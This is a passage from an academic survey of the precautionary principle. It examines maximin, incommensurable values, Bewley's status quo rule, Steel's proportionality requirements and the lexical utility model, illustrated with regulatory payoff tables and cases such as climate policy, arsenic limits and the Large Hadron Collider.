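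In Sunstein's regulatory example, permitting a technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, compared with banning it. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but a government that can easily absorb a $10 million loss has little reason to ban it. Sunstein recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what following maximin would sacrifice. He thinks regulators can often answer these questions without knowing any probabilities, and describes this approach as a crude form of cost-benefit analysis.

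The economist David Kelsey, whom Sunstein cites, notes that the complaint that maximin sacrifices large gains to avoid small losses has no meaning if people can only rank outcomes and cannot say roughly how much worse one is than another. This defends maximin but creates a difficulty for Gardiner, because maximin needs only a ranking and his condition about gains seems to need more. A regulator who could not judge the size of the gains could apply the rule but could not tell whether his conditions for applying it were satisfied.

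Clarke argues that people who appeal to precaution often care a lot about the gains. Some defenders of genetically modified crops say the crops could secure the whole world's food supply. Opponents reply that this is unlikely, or that other methods would achieve it. Gardiner interprets these replies as arguments that his condition about gains holds. Clarke finds this implausible because the opponents plainly care about food security too.

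Gardiner is at least partly right. If the world could be fed equally well without the crops, permitting them gains little, even though food security is enormously important. But the claim that the crops are unlikely to feed the world is itself a judgment of probability. If that judgment is reliable, Gardiner's condition about missing probabilities holds only for the crops' harms. If it isn't, the gain might still be large.

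Climate change may fit his conditions less well than he supposed. The philosopher Henry Shue has used a version of the argument to defend ambitious cuts in emissions. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) object that Rawls constructed his choice to have two well-defined options, one of which had an acceptable worst outcome. They argue that nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system for the whole world would look like, or how to build one in time. Ambitious policies might also drive polluting industries abroad, or provoke voters into electing a government that abandons climate policy. Some measures may carry catastrophic risks of their own.

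If so, maximin does not guarantee the acceptable minimum in Gardiner's condition about gains. However, uncertainty about the costs of cutting emissions does not show that the worst result of cutting them is as bad as the collapse of civilisation. The objection is stronger against using maximin to design a climate policy than against using it to reject inaction.

Shue also gives a different reason for setting gains aside. The people who would benefit from continued emissions are alive now, while most of those who might suffer a catastrophe haven't been born yet. He argues that gambling with the future of people not yet born would exploit them, so the present generation isn't entitled to gains made this way, even if they are large. The argument is less helpful where the people who would gain also bear much of the risk, as the hungry might with genetically modified crops.

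Gardiner's condition about gains is the most important of his conditions. Clarke calls it the most limiting, and the arithmetic in the regulator's example supports him. If restriction gave up only 1 instead of 90, it would have the higher expected value whenever the probability of a hazard exceeded about one in a thousand. A regulator who couldn't estimate the probability might still be confident that it was higher than that. When the forgone gain is large, there is no such safety margin, and not knowing the probabilities doesn't by itself make the gain less valuable.

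Even when the potential gains are small, the requirement that threats be realistic has to exclude those with a probability below one in a thousand. Sunstein observes that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic must be able to say something about its probability. Clarke reports that Gardiner admits he has not found a principled way to separate realistic threats from the rest. The principle probably needs a rough lower limit on probability, even though it can work without precise probabilities.

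### Infinite risk aversion and the problem of many hazards

Economists often object that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion, who would accept any sacrifice to make a bad outcome slightly less likely. Sunstein imagines a choice between two options. The first offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of something terrible. The second offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second option, which looks absurd.

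In the regulator's example, restriction has the higher expected value only if the loss exceeds about 90,000 when the probability of the hazard is one in a thousand, or about 90 million when it is one in a million. Someone who preferred restriction at every probability above zero would have to regard the loss as infinite.

Sunstein nevertheless rejects the objection because it assumes probabilities where none can be assigned. If someone follows maximin only when probabilities are unknown, that does not show how much they would sacrifice to avoid a known one-in-a-million risk. Critics who deny that Knightian uncertainty exists would not accept this reply. But Sunstein accepts the objection under bounded uncertainty. If a regulator knew that the probability of a hazard was between 0.02% and 0.05%, permission would have an expected value of about 99 or 100 throughout that range and restriction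 about 10, yet maximin would still favour restriction.

He considers it more serious that a society may face many uncertain catastrophes at once. There might be 10, 20 or 1,000 of them, along with just as many hazards that are bad or extremely bad, but never catastrophic, and have known probabilities of up to 90%. If every hazard is expensive to eliminate, a society that followed maximin would spend heavily on the potential catastrophes. Repeated precautions could make it poor, and after dealing with even one potential catastrophe it might have nothing left for an extremely bad event that was almost certain to happen.

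Gardiner could reply that his conditions should apply to the combined cost. People may care little about the price of one precaution but a great deal about the price of a thousand, so the principle would not require them to buy all thousand. They would still have to choose which to buy, and maximin is a poor guide to that choice. Suppose a society faces ten hazards, each of which could destroy it, and can afford to eliminate only nine. Its worst outcome is destruction whether it eliminates nine or none, so maximin applied to the whole budget gives it no reason to eliminate any. The Hurwicz rule favours spending nothing, because the expense makes the best outcome worse without improving the worst one. Yet eliminating nine of the hazards is surely worth something, whatever their probabilities.

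### Other forms of precaution against catastrophe

The philosopher Mariam Thalos (2009) argues in *There is no core to precaution* that Gardiner has not found the core of precaution because it has none. She describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that together they match people's intuitions better than his principle does. In her view, precaution consists of many separate things, each appropriate at a different stage between meeting a dilemma and resolving it. She also denies that anyone can rank them from weak to strong, though Gardiner tries to, placing his own principle in the middle.

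Thalos is probably right that no single decision rule covers all precautions. Dividing a safe animal dose by 100, for instance, involves no comparison of worst outcomes. A regulator who adopts Gardiner's principle will therefore need other precautions as well, but this does not show that maximin is a bad rule when his conditions hold.

Sunstein has also defended a limited version of the precautionary principle. *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2005) proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks without known probabilities, and suggested that regulators might do best to follow maximin in such cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gave three reasons for taking precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Second, politicians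 may delay without good reason when precautions cost money immediately and the benefits come much later. The third reason is the difference between risk and uncertainty.

This principle is broader than Gardiner's in one respect, because the arguments about misjudged losses and political delay apply even when the probabilities are known. It is also more flexible about what to do. Farber notes that Sunstein offers several increasingly strict versions, so a government can accept the principle without committing to remove the worst case at any cost.

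Sunstein has remained wary of maximin. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", likely to reduce well-being, though he describes four conditions under which it is attractive. By 2024 he thought it made most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cause extremely large losses. This is close to Gardiner's position, but it compares the magnitudes explicitly. Sunstein offers no rule for harder cases, but he considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that governments may then take too many precautions.

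## The case from harms that share no common measure

Gardiner and Sunstein both expect a regulator to compare the size of a forgone gain with that of a threatened loss. Some defenders of precaution doubt that this is always possible. If there is no answer to how many tonnes of cheap fish the survival of a river dolphin is worth, the regulator has no break-even probability, however good the evidence about the hazard. It is less obvious that this favours restriction, because the lack of a common measure seems to count as much against restricting as against permitting.

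### No common unit, no ranking and no exchange

People who call a harm and a benefit incommensurable sometimes mean only that the two have no common unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some authors reserve the word for this case, in which a person can rank things but cannot say how much better one is than another. For example, someone may clearly prefer oatmeal to cereal without knowing by how much. The regulator then cannot calculate a break-even probability but can still use maximin, which requires only a ranking of the outcomes.

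A stronger claim is that two outcomes can't be ranked at all, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Incommensurability in this sense can make maximin unusable too. Suppose the worst result of permitting a new crop is the loss of a native plant, and the worst result of banning it is a series of poor harvests. If they can't be ranked, the regulator can't tell which option has the less bad worst outcome.

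Other people call two goods incommensurable when they refuse to exchange one for the other. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines someone offering a married person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks the indignation reflects a belief that companionship and money are incommensurable, and he thinks only people who hold this belief are capable of companionship. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason, and he denies that they are.

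Raz's view therefore differs from what the philosopher James Griffin calls trumping, an extreme kind of ranking in which any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. Lexical priority for preventing catastrophe would require such a ranking.

Refusing to sell something also differs from refusing to put it at any risk. Parents who would not accept any sum for a child's life still drive the child to school. A community that would never sell its forest might agree to a road that slightly raises the chance of a fire. The refusal to sell may explain why compensation would be an insult, but a regulator can't use it to decide how large a risk to allow. Chang objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That dependence is especially awkward for a regulator, who acts for people with different conventions.

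### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that some things have no ranking starts from another of Raz's examples. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. But a small raise for the lawyer doesn't seem to make the legal career better than the musical one. The careers are therefore not equally good either.

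The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. Its general form is:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

The same test can be applied to an environmental decision. Suppose officials cannot choose between building a dam that would power a town and protecting the fish that spawn on the site. An engineer then finds a way to get 1% more power from the dam. If the two options had been exactly equal, the extra power would have to settle the question in favour of building, and it is hard to believe that it would.

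Some philosophers object that the options do have a ranking, but people lack the knowledge to discover it. If so, incommensurability is more uncertainty, about values as well as facts, and not a separate ground for precaution. John Broome attributes the difficulty to vagueness. It may be indeterminate whether one career is better than another, just as it can be indeterminate whether someone is bald. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate in this way, though he rejects the principle on which Broome bases his case.

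Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that the options may be neither better, worse nor equal, but argues that they can still be related in a fourth way, "on a par". Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable to him. Since one small step could hardly make comparable artists incomparable, she concludes that Mozart is comparable to Michelangelo too.

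None of these views gives a regulator a figure for the loss in a hard case. But Chang's example of the bad sculptor suggests a limit on how many cases are hard. Very different things are often easy to compare when one is a poor specimen of its kind or is terrible. Human extinction is plainly worse than doing without a new shampoo. The claim that a harm and a benefit have no ranking is most plausible for moderate harms and least plausible for catastrophes, which defenders of precaution worry about most.

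The doubt about a catastrophe is over how much worse it is than other harms, which matters when comparing options that carry different probabilities of harm. A regulator may be certain that extinction is worse than losing a valuable technology, yet be unable to rank a one-in-a-million chance of extinction against the certain loss of the technology. Ranking the outcomes is therefore not enough to rank the options. For catastrophes, the claim that harms share no common unit is easier to defend than the stronger claim that they cannot be ranked, and it is enough to cause the problem.

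### Aldred's principle and an illustration

In *Justifying precautionary policies*, Aldred (2013) draws on decision theory and political philosophy to develop a qualitative version of the precautionary principle, with climate change as his example. He argues that some flexible combination of incommensurability and the kind of uncertainty Keynes and Knight described can justify precautionary action. The "greater" the uncertainty, the "less" incommensurability is needed, and vice versa. The quotation marks are Aldred's, and neither uncertainty nor incommensurability has an obvious unit of measurement.

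The regulator's payoff table can show how such an inverse relation might arise, though this example is not Aldred's. The loss of 1,000 becomes a loss of *L*, whose size is open to dispute.

| | Technology is harmless | Technology is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | +100 | −*L* |
| Restrict | +10 | 0 |

By the same calculation as before, permission has the higher expected value when *p* is below 90/(90 + *L*). Suppose reasonable people could defend any value of *L* from 100 to 10,000. The break-even probability is then about 47% when *L* is 100 and 0.9% when *L* is 10,000. For every *p* in between, permission is better on some defensible values of *L* and restriction is better on others. Even a regulator who knew *p* was exactly 3% could not settle the choice, because restriction would be better only if *L* were above 2,910.

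Uncertainty can have the same effect without any dispute about values. Restriction wins only if *L* is above 8,910 when *p* is 1%, but only above 360 when *p* is 20%. If the regulator knows only that *p* lies between 1% and 20%, any single value of *L* between 360 and 8,910 leaves the choice unsettled.

The condition for restriction to win is equivalent to *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*) > 90. The left side multiplies the loss by the odds of a hazard, so a larger loss can make up for lower odds, and vice versa. Suppose the regulator starts with estimates of 5% for *p* and 1,000 for *L*. Permission then wins easily, with an expected value of 45 against 9.5 for restriction. The next table gives the loss above which restriction wins if the evidence also allows higher probabilities.

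| Highest probability the evidence allows | Loss above which restriction wins at that probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,710 |
| 6% | 1,410 |
| 8% | 1,035 |
| 10% | 810 |

If *p* is known to be 5%, the choice is unsettled only if somebody can defend a loss of more than 1,710. If *p* might be as high as 8%, a loss of just over 1,035 is enough. If it might be as high as 10%, the original figure of 1,000 leaves the choice unsettled even if nobody disagrees about values. If the regulator knows nothing about *p*, any loss above zero does.

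A range of values is only a rough model of incommensurability. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues, with a mathematical proof, that intervals cannot represent items on a par. The illustration better fits Broome's view, or the situation of a regulator who must answer to people with different but reasonable valuations.

The analyst also has to choose the range, and one who stops at 2,000 instead of 10,000 will find far fewer unsettled choices. The economist Elizabeth Baldwin likewise argues that existing approaches in climate economics have considered only a very narrow range of possible losses from warming, and that they prescribe a similarly conservative range of policies. She uses a model that allows for incomplete preferences under Knightian uncertainty.

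### From an unsettled choice to a precaution

In all of these calculations, greater uncertainty or incommensurability leaves the choice open rather than favouring restriction. If it is reasonable to put *p* anywhere from 1% to 20% and *L* anywhere from 100 to 10,000, a conservationist can cite the highest figures, on which permission is worth −1,920 and restriction 8. A manufacturer can cite the lowest, on which permission is worth 98 and restriction 9.9.

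Theories of rational choice don't settle whether to choose permission or restriction when the two can't be ranked. Under one theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls optimization, people may choose an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative, so neither choice is justified. Under another, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximization, people may choose an option as long as no alternative is better, so both choices are justified. An argument from incommensurability to precaution therefore requires a further premise.

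One possible rule is that people should give priority to what they cannot replace. This has some appeal, because a society that delays a technology can often adopt it later, but nobody can bring back an extinct species. Aldred (2012), in *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle*, interprets irreversibility in terms of incommensurability rather than the usual option value.

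Many things are irreplaceable without being incommensurable. Griffin points out that someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate loses something that vanilla cannot replace, even if they clearly prefer vanilla. Many decisions also risk irreplaceable losses on both sides. A patient who dies while a regulator delays a medicine is as irreplaceable as a species. Prioritizing what is irreplaceable is a good tiebreaker when restriction sacrifices only time or money, but restriction is already easiest to defend in those cases.

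Another possible premise is that regulators must be able to justify a loss to the people who bear it. Suppose a regulator permits a mine that destroys a fishery a village has depended on for centuries. Normally the regulator could tell the villagers that the gain was larger than their loss, and compensate them from the gain. If the gain and the loss have no common measure, the regulator can't honestly say that the gain was larger or that the compensation makes up for the loss. If the regulator had refused the mine, its owners would have lost money, which compensation could replace.

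Incommensurability matters here because it deprives the regulator of the ordinary justification. Shue's argument about gambling with the future of people not yet born has a similar structure. But people who lose from a restriction can also demand a justification, and their losses are not always financial. *The Politics of Certainty* interprets the precautionary principle as a rule about which claims policy-makers should act on. It suggests that procedural fairness may give policy-makers reasons to be very reluctant to act on claims that scientists have not established. If a regulator bans a product on suspicion, both the company and its customers could make this complaint.

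The duty to justify therefore favours restriction mainly when the people at risk would get little of the benefit, and when money could compensate those who would go without it. It supports restriction much less when the same people would bear the risk and get the benefit, as the users of a new medicine do.

### Bewley's status quo rule

A preference for the status quo would also break the tie. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, Bewley (2002) drops the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. In his theory, people have a set of probabilities and prefer one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set. He then adds an "inertia assumption" that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative.

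In the regulator's original example, with a loss of 1,000 and a probability between 1% and 20%, permission is about 79 better than restriction at 1% and 128 worse at 20%. Neither option is better across the whole range, so the status quo stands, which keeps the technology off the market if it is new.

But if the technology is already on sale, the same rule keeps it there. The rule would have protected the asbestos industry until the case for a ban held on every probability. Climate change is a harder case for anyone who wants to use the rule for precaution. In one version of Bewley's theory, the status quo is whatever the person was already planning to do. For most countries that would mean continuing to emit, and a plan to cut emissions would have to be better on every probability. A defender of precaution could instead treat an undisturbed climate as the status quo, but they would have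 to argue for that baseline, and the case for precaution would then rest mostly on that argument.

Bewley writes that inertia, or favouring the status quo, is "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", and that choosing an option with no ranking against the status quo would be equally rational. He values the assumption partly because it stops people from making a series of choices that each seem justified but leave them where they began with less money. For example, someone might leave a musical career for a legal career that they cannot rank against it, leave that for a musical career slightly worse than the first, and then pay to get the original one back. A regulator who alternated between bans and licences could waste money in the same way.

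The danger of going in circles is as much a reason to stick to a policy of permission as to one of precaution. Broome also doubts that going in circles is always irrational. He thinks people may reverse an earlier decision as long as they repudiate it.

Inertia can even lead people to miss a plan whose expected gain is positive on every probability they consider. In Bewley's example, a person borrows against a future income of 3 or 5, believing that the chance of the lower income is between one in six and one in three. Insurance against the lower income might become available after the person has borrowed. A person who ignores this possibility when borrowing will, under inertia, decline the insurance later, because buying it is not better on every probability in that range. Borrowing slightly more from the start, with a plan to buy a little insurance if it became available, would have had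 a positive expected gain across the whole range. Similarly, a regulator who considers each technology only when it arrives may miss a package of licences and safeguards that would clearly have been worth adopting.

### Choosing with several permissible rankings

Incommensurability doesn't mean that anything goes. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Rush Stewart describes a way of choosing when more than one ranking of the options is permissible. An option is acceptable if it comes top of at least one permissible ranking. He considers three options and two rankings:

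- X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z.
- Z is better than Y, and Y is better than X.

The two rankings order every pair of options differently, so no pair has a settled order. If only X and Y were available, both would be acceptable, and the same is true of Y and Z. But when all three are available, only X and Z are acceptable, because Y is not first in either ranking.

Suppose a regulator must choose between free sale, a weak licence and a ban. Free sale scores 100 for benefits and 0 for safety, the ban scores 0 and 100, and the licence scores 40 for each. If the regulator gives benefits a weight of *w* and safety a weight of 1 − *w*, free sale is worth 100*w*, the ban is worth 100(1 − *w*), and the licence is worth 40 whatever the weights. The licence beats free sale only if *w* is below 40%, and beats the ban only if *w* is above 60%, so no weight makes it the best of the three.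 If it had scored 60 for each, it would have been the best at every weight between 40% and 60%.

A regulator can therefore reject a bad compromise without knowing how to weigh safety against benefits. But the order in which an agency considers its options can hide the mistake. An agency might first choose the licence over free sale, citing safety, and later choose it over a ban, citing the benefits. Each choice is defensible on some weights, but no single set of weights supports both. The agency can avoid this by carrying every acceptable option forward to the next stage. Stewart's method then gives the same answer whatever order the agency follows, a property economists call path independence.

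His method still allows both extremes, so it does not by itself recommend precaution. Stewart discusses a second step that does. The regulator first keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one permissible probability, then chooses the one whose lowest expected value is highest. With a loss of 1,000 and a probability between 1% and 20%, both permission and restriction pass the first step. The lowest expected value is −120 for permission and 8 for restriction, so the regulator restricts the technology. Stewart's theorems also show that some precautionary rules conflict with trade-offs even when options are incommensurable.

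This rule uses caution only to choose among the options that remain after weighing trade-offs, which makes it easier to accept than maximin alone. But the second step is still cautious, and someone who doubts that unsettled choices call for caution will want a reason to adopt it. Stewart also explains the rule by assuming, for simplicity, that the values of the outcomes are settled, so it addresses missing probabilities more clearly than harms that share no common measure.

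### Trade-offs that governments make every day

Critics can object that governments compare supposedly incomparable things all the time when they set arsenic limits, choose which hospitals to fund, and build roads on which they know people will die. Each decision seems to put a price on something, so for these critics the only question is whether officials calculate the price openly, as in cost-benefit analysis. Aldred (2002), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Incommensurability and Rough Equality*, examines the widely held view that some things cannot be meaningfully priced, which, if correct, would substantially limit the method's scope.

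The usual reply is that people can choose between two things without having compared their value. If a government builds a dam that destroys a fishery, it has chosen the dam over the fishery, but it doesn't follow that the dam was worth more. The officials may have faced a deadline or settled the matter by a vote, and they might have decided otherwise the following week.

Bewley supports this reply by distinguishing two ideas of rationality. The first is that people act to serve their preferences where they have them, and the second is that every action reveals a preference. He rejects the second because it implies that people always do what they want, even when forced by threats of violence. He accepts that behaviour alone cannot show whether a person was indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. But this also means that a choice does not prove the person could compare the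 options.

A long record of choices is better evidence than a single choice. If a government consistently protected wetlands when this cost less than a certain amount per hectare, and drained them when it cost more, it would be hard to deny that the government had an exchange rate between wetlands and money. If it treated similar wetlands differently from year to year, the record could reflect incommensurability, but also carelessness or lobbying. Even a perfectly consistent record might only reflect a convention that officials adopted to make their work predictable. It would show that they can apply a price, but not whether another price would have been just as reasonable.

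The objection does succeed against anyone who thinks that incommensurability excuses a regulator from choosing. Refusing to price the fishery does not stop the dam from being built or the town from needing power. Some government trade-offs also involve only one kind of good. If one safety programme saves a life for $1 million and another saves a similar life for $50 million, moving money from the second to the first would save more lives, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require comparing lives with anything else.

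## The case for putting catastrophe first and keeping costs in proportion

A regulator who cannot put a price on a catastrophe can still give its prevention lexical priority. This means choosing the option least likely to end in catastrophe, and using ordinary costs and benefits only to choose between equally safe options. The regulator then doesn't have to decide how much cheaper food would make up for the loss of a species. But the regulator must still decide which outcomes count as catastrophes, and the rule could justify enormous expense against very unlikely threats. Steel's 2015 reconstruction of the precautionary principle is meant to keep that expense in proportion.

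### Consistency and efficiency

Several decision rules lead to the same choice when Gardiner's conditions hold. Steel objects that this leaves a regulator without guidance when the conditions don't hold. In his own approach, the regulator adjusts the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy to fit the principle to the case.

He limits the choice of precautions with two requirements, consistency and efficiency, which he jointly calls proportionality. Consistency rules out a precaution if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it would also recommend against it. Efficiency then favours the less costly of the remaining precautions.

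The arsenic case can illustrate consistency. In the worst estimates, 112 people a year would die under the old limit and 29 under the stricter one. A version of the precautionary principle that rules out any limit under which more than 20 people a year might die rules out both, so it cannot justify the stricter limit. A version that sets the threshold at 50 rules out only the old limit, so it can consistently recommend the stricter one.

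Steel tests each version of the precautionary principle to answer the charge that the principle either forbids everything or adds nothing. If a version condemns the remedy it recommends, the regulator drops it and tries another. A version that passes recommends something definite, so it does more than permit action without proof. Steel's meta-precautionary principle also rules out versions that demand so much evidence that uncertainty always blocks action.

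This approach works well for climate change. One version calls for restricting any activity that could cause a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. Greenhouse gas emissions qualify, because warming may set off feedbacks that make it much worse. A carbon tax would raise prices and eliminate some jobs, but it is hard to describe a comparable mechanism by which it would cause a catastrophe. If a particular climate measure carries a catastrophic risk of its own, as Steigleder and colleagues fear, the regulator must, to be consistent, reject it and find another. This version would require inaction only if every effective measure carried such a risk.

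Steel's example of a failure is pre-emptive war. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend an attack such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nobody can defend the attack as a precaution.

Steel adopts the consistency requirement because he thinks simpler solutions fail. Sandin suggested reading each precaution in its context. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is guarding against infection, and on this view the spread of resistant bacteria lies outside that context. Steel replies that nothing justifies ignoring resistance when deciding how doctors should prescribe. Other defenders argue that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a regulation is something a government does, so the harm it causes would count as harm done, and the argument would weigh against regulating.

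However, a regulator can be consistent and still have a wide choice of thresholds. In the arsenic case, consistency excludes a threshold of 20 deaths but allows both 50, which supports the stricter limit, and 200, which rules out neither limit. Someone who already wants the stricter limit can pick any figure from 29 to 111. Setting the threshold before the estimates come in would make this harder, though someone would still have to defend the figure.

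Efficiency is also much weaker than a cost-benefit test, because it compares precautions only with one another and doesn't test whether the cheapest is worth its cost. It is easy to apply when two precautions protect people equally well, but when the cheaper one protects them less, the regulator must first decide how much protection is enough. Only consistency limits spending, by requiring that the cost not amount to the kind of harm that the version of the principle is meant to prevent. If that harm is a catastrophe, the limit is very high.

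### A utility in two parts

In 2021 the philosophers Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches made this priority explicit in a formal model, which Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out before criticising it. In its simplest form, each outcome has two utilities. The first, *u*₁, is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it is not. The second, *u*₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. An option A has an expected value for each, summed over the possible states *s*ᵢ:

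EU₁(A) = Σ *p*(*s*ᵢ | A) × *u*₁(A, *s*ᵢ)

EU₂(A) = Σ *p*(*s*ᵢ | A) × *u*₂(A, *s*ᵢ)

Because *u*₁ is either −1 or 0, EU₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe. The rule selects the option with the higher EU₁ and compares EU₂ only if the options have equal EU₁. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

If the hazard in the regulator's example is a catastrophe, the payoff table becomes:

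| | Technology is harmless | Technology is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | (0, +100) | (−1, −1,000) |
| Restrict | (0, +10) | (0, 0) |

EU₁ is −*p* for permission and 0 for restriction, so the rule requires restricting the technology at every probability above zero. If the regulator instead adopts a de minimis threshold and disregards any catastrophe with a probability of 1% or less, the choice in those cases depends on ordinary value.

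| Probability of catastrophe | Expected value alone | Lexical rule | Lexical rule with a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Permit | Restrict | Permit |
| 0.5% | Permit | Restrict | Permit |
| 3% | Permit | Restrict | Restrict |
| 10% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

With the threshold, the verdict changes at 1% rather than the 8.3% under expected value alone, and the size of the benefit no longer affects where it changes. The lexical rule would still restrict the technology at 3% even if its value when harmless were a million instead of 100.

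The threshold can also make the rule less cautious than a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose the loss were 100,000 instead of 1,000. At a probability of 0.5%, permission would have an expected value of about −400 and restriction about 10, so a cost-benefit calculation would favor restricting the technology. A regulator who ignored catastrophes with a probability below 1% would permit it. A threshold meant to serve precaution therefore has to fall as the possible loss rises, so regulators still have to compare losses to set it.

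Without a threshold, the model requires very little information. A regulator under Knightian uncertainty can reach a verdict knowing only that permission might cause the catastrophe and restriction could not. Bartha and DesRoches also show how to turn the model into a qualitative rule for cases without numbers. If both options might cause a catastrophe, the rule selects the one less likely to do so, whereas Sunstein's strong principle would forbid both. To apply the rule, however, someone must know which option is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

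The model keeps all the standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity implies that, however bad an outcome is, people should accept a gamble that risks it if the chance of something better than they have now is high enough. Dropping this axiom gives catastrophe its priority and avoids the impossibility theorems discussed under "Whether a precautionary rule can allow trade-offs".

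### Several catastrophes at once

Maximin gave a society facing ten deadly hazards no reason to eliminate nine of them. Steel and Bartha's more general model from 2023 does better because, as Stefánsson reports, it requires minimising the expected number of catastrophes when several equally bad ones could happen together. Some catastrophes are "terminal", meaning nothing afterwards makes any difference, and human extinction is the clearest example. For these, the aim is to minimise the probability that one happens.

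If each of the ten hazards had an independent probability of 1%, eliminating nine would cut the expected number of catastrophes from 0.1 to 0.01, and the probability of at least one from about 9.6% to 1%. The spending serves both aims, but the best way to divide a budget can depend on which aim a society adopts. For example, a society might have to choose between splitting its money between two independent hazards and spending it all on one.

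| Use of the money | Remaining risk from A | Remaining risk from B | Expected number of catastrophes | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between A and B | 20% | 20% | 0.40 | 36% |
| All spent on B | 39% | 0% | 0.39 | 39% |

If the hazards are floods that would each destroy a different city, the society should spend everything on B. If either hazard would end humanity, it should split the money. Splitting leaves a 4% chance that both hazards strike, which would destroy two cities in the flood case but would be no worse than a single strike in the extinction case.

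Sunstein worried that a society might ruin itself by guarding against one catastrophe after another. The lexical model gives priority to lowering the long-run risk of catastrophe, so it would not justify ruinous precautions if poverty would leave the society more exposed to later hazards. But any spending that reduced that risk even slightly would still come before schools and roads.

People can also disagree about what belongs in the first part of the utility. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2025), in *Reasonable Precaution or Unjust Discrimination?*, discuss a business owner who told a court that he had refused to hire applicants of a certain geographical origin for safety reasons, and the exclusion of men who have sex with men from blood donation. They generalise the lexical model to include ethical catastrophes as well as physical ones. If discrimination can count as a catastrophe, an employer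 can't claim lexical priority for safety alone. The employer then has to compare the safety risk with the discrimination, and a simple ordering no longer settles the decision.

### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson argues that the lexical model must have one of three flaws: it lets a trivial difference have extreme consequences, it permits cyclical choices, or it sometimes forbids every available option.

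He illustrates the extreme consequences with a government deciding, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, whether to lock down. Suppose its economists agree on how many billions a lockdown would cost, and its health experts agree that staying open would put at most 9,999 more patients in intensive care. The government counts 10,000 as a catastrophe. It is about to stay open when one more expert, whom everyone considers the least trustworthy of the group, predicts 10,000. Because there is some chance that he is right, under the lexical rule no economic gain could now justify staying open.

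If money can compensate for the risk of 9,999 patients but no amount can compensate for the risk of 10,000, the ten-thousandth patient must matter enormously more than the one before. A defender might say that hospitals have room for exactly 9,999, so the next patient forces doctors to ration care. Stefánsson replies that only one person would then go without a bed, and that each patient would have, on average, a one in 10,000 chance of being that person. This is regrettable, but it hardly explains so large a difference.

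The natural response is to make the threshold vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, but this makes the government's preferences circular. Suppose 1,000 patients are clearly not a catastrophe and 20,000 clearly are. The government starts with a policy that would put 1,000 people in intensive care. It prefers a second policy that would add one patient and bring a large economic gain, and then a third that would add another patient and another large gain. After 19,000 such steps, it reaches a policy that risks 20,000 patients. No gain can make up for that, so it prefers the policy it started with.

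A defender could instead say that at some point in the sequence there is no fact about whether the next policy is better. If the government may then choose either policy, it can still end up back at the policy it started with. If it may choose neither, the rule paralyses it, as Sunstein said precautionary principles do. The model's designers offered it as coherent and free of paralysis, so either result is a problem for it.

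Some catastrophes do have a natural boundary. Humanity either becomes extinct or survives, and Stefánsson grants for the sake of argument that this may be a difference in kind. The problem then moves from the outcome to its probability. Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics warned that it might create a black hole that would end humanity. Several sued, but the courts dismissed their claims, and CERN's safety review concluded that nature had already produced such collisions many times without harm. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, but he doesn't think anyone could be 100% certain that it was safe. The arguments of one critic, the biochemistry professor Otto Rössler, should arguably have raised the probability of disaster by a minute amount. Under the lexical rule, that was enough to require CERN to abandon the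 experiment, whatever physics might have gained from it.

A de minimis threshold would let CERN ignore Rössler's warning. But if a second professor's letter agreeing with him raised the probability of catastrophe from just below the threshold to just above it, that small change would turn the experiment from permissible to forbidden.

If the threshold is vague, preferences can become circular again. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government a higher national income in exchange for a negligible chance of human extinction, then a still higher income for a very slightly larger chance, and so on. Each offer looks better than the last, but the government ends up accepting a risk it would have refused at the start.

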